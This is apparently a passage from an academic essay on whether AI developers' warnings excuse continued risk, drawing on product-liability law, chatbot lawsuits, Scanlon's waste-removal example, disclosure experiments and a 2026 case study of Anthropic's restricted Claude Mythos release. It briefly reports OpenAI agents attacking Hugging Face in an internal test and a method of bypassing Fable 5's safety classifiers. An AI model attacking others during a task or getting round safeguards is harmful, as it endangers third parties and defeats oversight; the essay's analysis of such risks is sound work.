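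Hecht also thought the wheel's makers were more to blame. Unlike Goodrich, they could have stamped the size where mechanics would see it, or shaped the wheel so that a 16-inch tyre would not go on.

The majority accepted that the shortage of accidents with labelled tyres might persuade many juries, but did not think it settled the question. That seems right, because neither opinion gives the number of mechanics who tried to fit a labelled tyre to the wrong rim. Without that number, the low number of injuries could mean that the label worked or that few people made the mistake. Goodrich's evidence that 33 of 34 earlier lawsuits involved tyres without the picture would also be more informative if we knew how many tyres of each kind were in use.

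Both sides therefore agreed that a warning does not automatically excuse a dangerous design, but they disagreed about how much danger remained and whether a jury should decide. In the earlier AI example, a warning left 80 of 100 units of expected harm and a halt left 10. If those figures were right and the halt counted as a reasonable safer design, the warning would not be enough even under Hecht's reading of comment l.

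### When the safer choice is not to release

Halting an AI system may not count as a safer design. The Texas Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to show a safer design whose benefits exceed its costs and that would not destroy the product's usefulness or introduce equal or greater dangers. The Third Restatement has a similar requirement, intended to achieve what it calls optimal safety. Ausness explains in *Danger Is My Business* that manufacturers need to spend more on safety only as long as the extra spending prevents a greater amount in accident costs. Sellers of inherently dangerous products such as cigarettes and alcohol are generally not liable if they warn of risks that people may not already know about.

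Training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and limiting who can use certain functions can all count as design changes, since customers still get a useful model. Delaying a release is harder to fit into the test. If a tyre company could have made a stronger bead by waiting a year, a court would treat the stronger bead as the alternative design and the lost sales as part of its cost. An AI developer could be in the same position if it released a model a month before a known fix was ready. But if a plaintiff can argue only that another six months of testing might have turned up a solution, the court has no particular design to compare with the one on sale.

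The case where nobody knows how to make a model safer is more troubling. Comment l then normally treats an adequate warning as enough, so a developer could be in a stronger legal position if its model's dangers had no known solution. But morally, the developer has more reason to hold the model back if the danger is serious and no safer version is possible.

The Third Restatement has a narrow answer to this problem. Under comment e to section 2, some products may be so dangerous and have so little social value that a court could find them defective even if there is no safer alternative. The standard example is an exploding novelty cigar. A general-purpose AI model is unlikely to qualify because it has many valuable uses, which courts would have to weigh against harms that are much harder to estimate than those from the cigar.

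Personal autonomy is one of the main reasons Ausness gives for letting companies sell unsafe products. People may reasonably choose to take a risk, or to buy a cheaper product with fewer safety features. This is a good reason to let an adult buy whisky, but a much weaker one for releasing a model that other people could use to attack a hospital, because the patients have not chosen the risk. The rules on design defects therefore offer only limited guidance on whether a developer should release a model at all.

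They also apply only to products that someone sells or otherwise distributes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had sold them to the public. A claim over that kind of harm would more naturally rest on the ordinary duty of reasonable care.

### Warning customers without recalling the product

Section 10 of the Third Restatement's products volume requires a seller to warn about a danger it discovers after its product has left the factory, if a reasonable seller would do so. The duty applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk that is great enough to justify the burden of a warning. The seller must also be able to identify people who probably don't know about the risk and reach them with a warning they can act on.

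Section 11 makes a duty to recall much rarer. A seller can be liable for failing to recall a product if the government has specifically ordered the recall under a statute or regulation. A seller that starts a recall voluntarily can also be liable for carrying it out carelessly. Otherwise, it may have to warn its customers but not recall the product. It can still be liable if the product was defective when sold.

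One reason for this rule is the cost of recalls. If manufacturers had to recall older products after every safety improvement, they would have less reason to make improvements. Recalling tyres means finding them in garages and on vehicles all over the country, whereas a developer can withdraw a model running on its own computers without tracking down any copies.

A court might also decide that section 11 does not fit a model of this kind. A tyre manufacturer's part in the sale ends when it hands over the tyre, but an AI company supplies its model again each time a customer sends a request, so the company is still distributing a product it now knows to be dangerous.

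### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families of teenagers who died by suicide have begun to test these rules in lawsuits against AI companies. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. She claimed that the app was defectively designed, partly because it did not confirm users' ages, and separately that the company had failed to warn children and parents. The app already displayed a reminder that what its characters said was made up.

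In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, allowed both kinds of claim to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas or expression in its conversations. This early ruling let Garcia pursue the claims but did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided that question. Meanwhile, the company had partially halted the app by stopping users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

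The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They too pleaded defective design and failure to warn separately. They alleged that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing so that it could release GPT-4o before a Google event, so their complaint includes the kind of argument about delay that is difficult under product law. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

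OpenAI's reply resembles Goodrich's argument that Martinez would have been safe if he had followed the label. Under comment l, repeated advice to seek help would be relevant, but it would not by itself defeat a claim that OpenAI should have used a safer design. A person in a suicidal crisis may also be less able than a mechanic to act on a warning. California and Florida courts have not adopted the Third Restatement's strict requirement that a plaintiff prove a reasonable alternative design existed, although evidence of one can still help.

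The Raines proposed one by asking the court to require OpenAI's system to automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. That would halt a single dangerous conversation and leave the rest of the product available, so OpenAI could not easily object that the change would make the product useless. It might object that some people in distress would lose a source of help, and a court would have to weigh that harm against the deaths the change could prevent.

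## Whether a warning excuses continued risk: a waste-removal example and disclosure experiments

Goodrich and OpenAI both defended themselves by pointing to warnings that the injured person had received. Courts decide how far this defence works in law, but it also raises the moral question of why warning people about a danger should weaken their complaint when the danger harms them.

### The waste-removal example

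In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined town officials who have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes. The waste will eventually seep into the water supply if they leave it there, but digging it up will release some chemicals into the air and damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who breathe them. The officials choose a remote new site, fence off both sites and put up signs. They wet the waste, cover the lorries and move it when few people are about. They also warn everyone to stay indoors.

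The chemicals still injure a few people. One man missed all the newspaper stories, leaflets and loudspeaker vans, and went for his usual walk. A woman heard the warnings but was curious, so she slipped past the guards and climbed the fence.

The woman seems to have less to complain about than the man. Scanlon thinks her complaint is weak because the officials had already taken precautions and given her an easy way to stay safe. He rejects the explanation that she gave up her right to complain when she knowingly chose to go in, which he calls the Forfeiture View.

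He supports this with the case of a resident who hears the warning, forgets it and is exercising in his garden when the lorries pass. This resident never decides to take a risk, but if the officials did enough to warn and protect him, Scanlon thinks he is as responsible for his injury as the woman is for hers. The man who never heard the warning is in a worse position than either of them. The officials may have done everything they reasonably could, but they did not put the danger under his control.

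On this account, a warning matters morally because it gives people a usable chance to avoid harm. The residents of Scanlon's town only have to stay indoors while the lorries pass. If the chemicals lingered for a year, or came in through closed windows, the residents would have much stronger grounds for complaint despite the same leaflet. Scanlon adds that people can reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes, since everyone sometimes chooses badly. Sending the leaflet therefore would not excuse the officials from putting up the fence.

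The officials gave the woman who climbed the fence all the protection from contamination they owed her, but Scanlon says she still has a right to treatment or rescue from them unless a justified policy provides otherwise. Similarly, a developer that warned its customers about a system might still owe help to the people the system injured.

### Voorhoeve's criticism: warning everyone or reducing the danger

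The woman at the fence is a problem for Scanlon. He values the warning because it makes injury less likely, but it made her injury more likely by arousing her curiosity. He returned to the example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and conceded that she would have been better off if nobody had told her. He replied that people in general still have reason to want a warning, because it usually leads them to avoid the harm.

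Alex Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, finds this reply inadequate. Officials often know how a population will respond to a warning even when they can't predict what any particular person will do. If they know that a standard leaflet will draw one person to the site, they can't count the leaflet as a benefit to that person. Governments already use such knowledge when they replace text on cigarette packets with pictures because pictures work better.

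Voorhoeve turns the example into a choice between policies. One person, Curious, will visit the site if she gets a standard warning. Another, Walker, will go for his stroll unless a warning reaches him. The officials know there will be one person of each kind but not who they will be.

| Policy | What happens to Curious | What happens to Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: a standard warning reaches the whole town | Goes to the site and suffers severe, permanent lung damage | Stays indoors, unharmed |
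| Vivid Warning: a more persuasive warning costs more and misses one person | Stays indoors, unharmed | Goes out and suffers severe, permanent lung damage |
| Low Emissions: a cover over the work cuts the danger, but the warning misses one person | Stays indoors because there is nothing to see | Goes out and has a cough for a week |

Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, because Curious, unlike Walker, could have avoided being injured. Scanlon's theory has trouble explaining this preference if the warning did Curious no good. The Forfeiture View can explain it, but is wrong about Low Emissions, where it implies that the officials should let Curious ruin her lungs to spare Walker a week's cough, since she could not complain.

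He proposes judging people's opportunities by what they could achieve and by how disposed they are to choose well. A chance to stay safe is worth something even to a person who wastes it, but less to someone strongly tempted to choose badly. If a person has no real chance to avoid a harm, we should look only at what happens to them. On his view, Inform Everyone is better than Vivid Warning, and Low Emissions is better than Inform Everyone.

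Low Emissions is the better policy even though its warning reaches fewer people, just as a stronger tyre bead can be better than a prominent label. Similarly, an AI developer with limited time before a release might protect more people by training a model to refuse dangerous requests than by warning every user about them.

### Why the project needs its own justification

Scanlon says the officials have to defend two claims. The first is that protecting the water supply is important enough to justify creating the risk and keeping people away from the area. The second is that they have done enough to protect people from the risk. Their warning supports only the second claim.

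Suppose the officials were digging up the waste to make room for a car park that the town did not need. They could use the same fences, signs and leaflets, and just as few people would be hurt. But an injured resident, or even one who had only lost a day indoors, could now object that nobody should have been digging in the first place, and improving the leaflets would not resolve that objection.

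This is easy to overlook because, as Scanlon points out, a person's choice is usually the last part of the justification to appear. We notice that the woman climbed the fence and forget that her choice counts against her only if the excavation was necessary and the precautions were adequate. A company's warning can distract people in a similar way, because anyone can read it but few outsiders see how the company decided that the risk was worth taking.

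The officials also have advantages that an AI developer lacks. Somebody else dumped the waste, and the officials act for the town rather than for shareholders. Most importantly, leaving the waste alone would poison the water. A developer that relied on Scanlon's example would have to show that not building its system, or switching it off, would be similarly harmful.

Some people do defend AI development in roughly this way. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction from AI because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers.

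Häggström objects to using such a figure as a limit for each new model, because the risks add up. If every release carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Häggström believes the actual risk is already in double-digit percentages, far higher than he would accept, although he admits that others may dispute this. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. His arithmetic does not depend on his own estimate, so even people who reject that estimate may find that a good reason for accepting the risk of one release does not justify a whole series.

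### People who cannot opt out

Häggström begins with an example in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would of course say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, and the possible benefits and losses were both far greater than in the taxi. The driver asked the passengers for permission, whereas Altman had asked hardly any of the people he might be endangering. He thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint.

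OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and no such catastrophe followed. This doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, any more than landing safely would show that the driver was right to jump. Häggström makes the same point about the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere but had recommended further work on the question. We now know that it could not have happened, but the people who went ahead with the test did not know that.

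Now suppose the driver announces a 1% chance that everyone will die, then accelerates without asking the passengers. They know as much as they would have if the driver had asked. They can tighten their seat belts, which helps a little, but they can't get out, and the announcement doesn't make them responsible for the jump.

The announcement also makes things worse for the driver, who can no longer claim ignorance of the danger. Häggström argues similarly that ignorance can't explain the conduct of AI companies' leaders. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25%. Also that year, both signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Häggström suggests other explanations for why they continue, including commercial pressure, a belief that someone else would do it anyway and greater trust in their own company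 than in its rivals, but he warns that these don't automatically excuse them.

Patients can refuse a medical treatment after hearing about its risks, but this kind of consent is hard to extend to a project that affects everybody. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit such projects. Without a veto, people have no right to opt out, so Hansson would not call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition had been met.

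Scanlon's officials do not have everyone's consent either. A resident who opposes the excavation must still stay indoors while it happens. The excavation can be fair to her because the town needs it and she can easily protect herself, so imposing a risk without each person's consent is not always wrong. But if people can neither refuse a risk nor avoid it, the case for imposing it has to be much stronger, and a private company is poorly placed to judge that for them. The company's warning may help the public decide whether to accept the risk, but it cannot substitute for the public's decision.

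Users of an AI system have more choice than other people, such as the patients of a hospital attacked with AI, who have not agreed to any terms. But the users' choice may not be a good one. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms and conditions without time to read them. The click is voluntary, but the earlier lectures give us reason to doubt that it settles much, because what matters is whether the person had a fair opportunity to choose.

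People who cannot opt out therefore do not become responsible for a harm just because they were warned about it. They can take on smaller responsibilities if the warning gives them something useful to do. If a developer tells a hospital about a flaw in its software and supplies a fix, the hospital should install the fix. If it doesn't, it shares the blame for an attack that the fix would have stopped. The developer must still justify releasing a system that made the attack possible.

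### How a warning can launder a risk

Laundering means using a warning to make a wrongful risk look acceptable without changing what makes it wrongful. It can happen in three ways, and none of them requires the speaker to be insincere:

- Speakers may feel that they have done their duty by warning people and are now free to carry on.
- Blame may shift to the people who heard the warning, so that after an accident everyone asks why they did not protect themselves.
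- Speakers may gain credit for their candour, which makes others more willing to tolerate the risk.

When people who have given a warning feel free to carry on, they may take risks they would otherwise have avoided, which may increase the danger. Shifting the blame may not change the danger, but it relieves the pressure on whoever could halt it. Voorhoeve cites surveys in which people tended to give priority to preventing harms that the victims could not avoid by choosing well. If a warning makes an unavoidable harm look avoidable, people may therefore give it less priority than they would if they knew it was unavoidable.

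Credit for candour is harder to judge because it is partly deserved, since admitting to a danger is better than hiding it. The praise helps to launder the risk only if people treat the admission as a reason to accept the danger. Critics who accuse Anthropic of laundering because it warns about AI while continuing to build it would therefore need to show that people accept the risk because of the warnings, as well as admiring the company's honesty.

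### The coin-jar experiment

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with conflicts of interest, where an adviser can gain from giving bad advice. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that almost every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. A doctor or financial adviser keeps the conflict but tells patients or clients about it so that they can allow for it.

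Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can backfire. Cain describes their experiment in detail in his doctoral dissertation. They assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar for only about ten seconds, from roughly three feet away. The advisers could examine it closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

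Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the guess was too high. In one group with this conflict, the estimators did not know about it. In another, they could read how the adviser was paid in a note in large bold type under the advice. The table gives the averages for jars whose true average value was $18.16.

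| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

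Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse. Advisers suggested values about $3.30 above their own private estimates when their conflict was undisclosed, and about $7.10 above when it was disclosed. The estimators seem to have become more sceptical after disclosure, since the average gap between the advice and their guesses grew by about $2.50. But the advice had risen by $4.00, so their scepticism did not make up for the extra exaggeration.

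With disclosure, estimators made larger errors on individual jars, and the increase was statistically significant. Their average guess was almost exactly right because high and low guesses cancelled each other out. Estimators earned money for being close on each jar, and their earnings fell, but the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for significance.

Even advisers with no conflict tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice could bring a guess closer to the truth by accident. Cain and his colleagues therefore also compared the guesses with the private estimates of advisers who were paid for accuracy. On that measure, the average error was $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

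Another experiment, with 261 people, used house sale prices, which participants could judge better. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when it was not disclosed and $255,000 when it was. Cain reports that disclosure had a similar effect on participants' earnings.

The experimenters had two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice, and exaggerated more to compensate. Or they may have felt that misleading someone was fair once that person knew about the conflict. Only under the second explanation did advisers treat the disclosure as an excuse, and the coin-jar experiment could not distinguish between the two. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in later studies, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

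People also struggle to ignore a number after learning that it is unreliable. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the United States population after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions still pulled their answers up or down, and the warnings had no significant effect. Unlike Scanlon's residents, who knew exactly how to respond to their warning, these students knew that they should distrust the number but didn't know what to replace it with.

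### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not change how they were paid. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest. Advisers learned how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while advisees saw only a small corner of it. Advisees earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the correct number.

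In the first experiment, advisers had no choice about their incentives, and all of them earned more if the advisee's estimate was too high. Disclosure backfired again, with advisers exaggerating by about 92 dots on average when their payment scheme was disclosed and by 29 when it was not. Advisees trusted the advice less after disclosure, but their estimates were further from the truth.

In the second experiment, advisers could choose between this kind of conflict and being paid for the advisee's accuracy. Requiring them to disclose their choice reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 63% to 33%. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, about 24% when disclosure was voluntary, and 16% when it was mandatory.

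Disclosure helped in these later experiments mainly because it changed what the advisers did. If the adviser had no reason to mislead them, advisees did not have to work out how much to discount the advice. Sah and Loewenstein give examples from outside the laboratory. Carmakers improved their designs after they had to publish ratings of how easily their cars rolled over, and restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner when they had to display hygiene grades.

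An AI developer that can halt is more like an adviser who can refuse a conflict of interest. Having to tell the public about a danger might therefore push the developer to remove it. But refusing the conflict cost advisers a few dollars at most, while a halt could cost a developer billions. Even with mandatory disclosure, a third of the advisers in the second experiment kept the conflict, and they gave more exaggerated advice than those who refused it.

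The experiments give little support to the idea that admitting a conflict of interest earns trust. In the third experiment, where disclosure was voluntary, advisees rated their trust in the advice at 3.9 out of 5 when the adviser had refused the conflict, and so had none to admit, and 2.8 when the adviser had accepted it. But a company that warns about its own product may seem more honest because it is speaking against its own interests, whereas an adviser who discloses a conflict gives people a reason to doubt the advice.

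Researchers disagree about how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This objection applies less to Sah and Loewenstein's later experiments, where the benefit came largely from advisers rejecting conflicts of interest rather than from advisees recognizing biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition gives less protection to people harmed by an AI system they never chose to use, because they can't switch to a competitor.

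### Whether good deeds license bad ones

The idea that disclosure makes advisers feel free to mislead people is an application of moral licensing, the theory that doing something good makes people more willing to do something bad afterwards. In the original demonstration, published by Monin and Miller in 2001, participants who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. If the theory is right, giving a warning might make a developer more willing to take risks.

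Recent attempts to confirm the theory have mostly failed. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of published experiments with samples two and a half times as large. About 73% of the original findings had shown licensing, but only 8% of the 25 new findings did. In another 20%, people who had behaved well continued to do so, and the remaining 72% showed no clear effect. Most of the original experiments had been too small to detect effects of the size the repeats found. A separate repeat of Monin and Miller's work, covered in PCI RR's *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (2024), also found no reliable effect, although an earlier large project had found a small one.

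Donnelly and her colleagues ran all their experiments online, which may have affected the results. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined results from 115 experiments involving 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found a licensing effect of about half a standard deviation when other people were watching and essentially no effect when nobody was. They suggest that licensing depends on how we appear to others, and that this explains why many online experiments failed to find it.

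Ferguson (2024) found a different pattern in another combined analysis. Good behaviour reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people then did something bad, rather than whether they did less good. The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

These two analyses give some reason to worry about public warnings. A company that warns a large audience and then continues with something dangerous is doing more than failing to be generous. But the evidence for licensing is too mixed to assume that a warning will make the speaker behave worse. The mixed evidence also makes it more plausible that the advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated simply because they expected estimators to discount their advice.

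All these experiments studied individuals, usually with little at stake, and no participant warned anyone about a risk of death. An AI company's decisions pass through executives, lawyers, investors and safety staff, who may restrain one another or each leave the responsibility to someone else. The experiments show how disclosure can leave people worse off, but we cannot use them to estimate how often AI companies' warnings do so.

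### What would show that a warning is not laundering

A warning does more than improve appearances if it changes the speaker's conduct or gives other people power to act. Whether it changed the speaker's conduct depends on what the speaker would have done without it. If a developer delays a release to avoid having to announce a known danger, the need to warn has changed its conduct, as it did for the advisers who refused the conflict of interest. But the warning has not changed the developer's conduct if it comes with a delay already planned because of a shortage of computing power.

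Scanlon's residents could act on the officials' warning by shutting their doors. The estimators learned that the advice they received was biased, but they had seen the jar for only ten seconds and had little else to rely on. An AI developer gives people more power to act if it sends technical details to those who defend computer networks and allows them time to prepare, or if it reports a danger to a regulator that can order a halt. A general statement that AI might be catastrophic may eventually influence voters and legislators, but most people can't do anything with it before the next release.

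A warning that does neither may have failed without being laundering. A scientist may warn about a danger that nobody can yet prevent, without offering the warning as a reason for anyone to carry on.

A developer can use even a useful warning to excuse the risk that remains. In the earlier example, the developer deserves credit for the 20 units of expected harm that its warning removed. But if it cites the warning as its reason for continuing to run the system, it is using that reduction to excuse the other 80 units.

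The coin-jar experiment also shows that silence can sometimes leave people better off than disclosure, a possibility the argument about saving one child or two left open. But the estimators made their smallest errors, measured against what the unbiased advisers thought the jars were worth, when the adviser had no conflict of interest. A developer that fears a warning will make its own conduct worse has a further reason to halt the system.

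## Claude Mythos: holding back a release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and partly halted its release. It kept the model from the public but let about fifty organisations that run or maintain important software use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

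### The evidence of danger

Attackers often break into computers through software flaws, and the most useful are those the developers don't know about, because nobody has fixed them. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of such flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

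Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, so outside evidence matters more. In April, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the institute had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

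A simulation can't show how often the model would succeed against real networks. But people use Firefox every day, and Mozilla would have repaired only flaws that were real. This evidence gave Anthropic good grounds for restricting the model, even if the company's own claims were somewhat exaggerated. The independent software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

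### How the warning and the restriction worked together

The same skill helps attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time. An attacker can use a flaw soon after finding it, while a defender has to confirm it, write a patch, and get users to install the patch. Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview first to give them a chance to finish this work before attackers had the same tool.

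Anthropic's public warning was meant for people outside the company. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared large-scale AI-driven attacks that year. In May it advised software companies to issue patches faster, and network operators to install them sooner and require more than a password at login. It also privately briefed the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*. Much of this gave people steps they could take before the next release.

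Anthropic could not publish everything it knew, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It reports flaws privately to the people who maintain the software and normally gives them up to 90 days before it publishes the details. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the report. Nobody can work out the report from the string, but changing the report would produce a different string. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can therefore check that the published report matches the original. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw was real or serious.

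Suppose Anthropic had given the same warning on 7 April but opened the model to all its customers that day. Many more defenders could have used it, including small companies and hospitals that had no place in Glasswing, but so could attackers. Serious flaws that the model found took an average of two weeks to patch. If users took another 30 days to install the patch, an attacker who found a flaw on the first day would have had 44 days to exploit it. Under Glasswing, if a maintainer learned of the flaw on 7 April and patching and installation took the same time, users would have been protected by 21 May, 19 days before Anthropic released a version of the model to the public.

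A warning could have shortened those 44 days only if people could work faster, and many could not. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, often depend on volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi predicted chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model.

Sceptics argued that the danger was overstated, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt the worst predictions about releasing Mythos Preview immediately, but it doesn't show that doing so would have been safe. One launch can go well by luck, and victims may not notice an intrusion for months.

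### What Glasswing found and what people fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic's update gives no total for how many the partners had fixed.

The figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself, are more complete. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May totals from the company's public tracking page, which Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

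| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Projects affected | Flaws known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

A flaw counts as patched once its maintainers have issued a repair, whether or not users have installed it. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90-day period, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and many maintainers had too much work. The first reason can't explain the November figures for flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, well over half of them would still have had no known patch more than five months later, although some may have turned out to be duplicates.

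In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and expecting people to trust it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, Garrity (2026) checked the records about five months after the launch. Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity still considered such AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

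Some secrecy protects users until flaws are fixed, but Anthropic could make its totals agree without revealing any flaws. In November it corrected three totals, lowering them after it found that many of its reports were duplicates.

Glasswing helped, because every patch that users installed before June closed a flaw before the public could use a Mythos-class model to look for it. But defenders were far from finished by June, and people whose software still had flaws depended on whatever safeguards Anthropic put on the public version.

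### Release, withdrawal and return

On 9 June Anthropic released the model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of danger. Perez explains that they diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

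A week earlier, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Amodei later said that the June release came after stronger safeguards were in place. Both statements could be true if Anthropic finished the work that week, or if it decided to block whole subjects because it could not yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. But a company that relies on a safeguard to justify a release should explain what changed that week.

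The government intervened three days after the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June without specific details of the national security concern. The order barred access by foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and led the company to withdraw both models from everyone. To shut out only some of its users, a company needs to have built a way to do so in advance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

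The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards but never stated the order's legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair legal process based on technical facts.

If other public models could already do the same things, withdrawing these two would have prevented little harm. That argument would also weaken Anthropic's own case for restricting Mythos, unless the company meant only the abilities that the method exposed. The government published no specific finding, so outsiders could not settle the dispute. The order halted the two models but gave other developers almost no useful warning, because they could not use it to check their own models for the same weakness.

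Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the method. According to Perez, access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Since Anthropic trained a new classifier, there was probably something worth fixing, even if the government handled the order badly. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so some of the defenders who lost Mythos 5 may have been able to keep working with Mythos Preview.

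OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that same month was less disruptive. The company complied under protest and had released the model by 9 July. Customers had to wait, but few could have built their work around a model they had not yet received, whereas Fable 5's users might already have done so. Perez attributes the government's influence over OpenAI to voluntary agreements. We can't learn much from either the withdrawal or this delay about what the companies would have done by themselves. We can learn more from Anthropic's decision in April, because no government had ordered it.

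### What the delay cost

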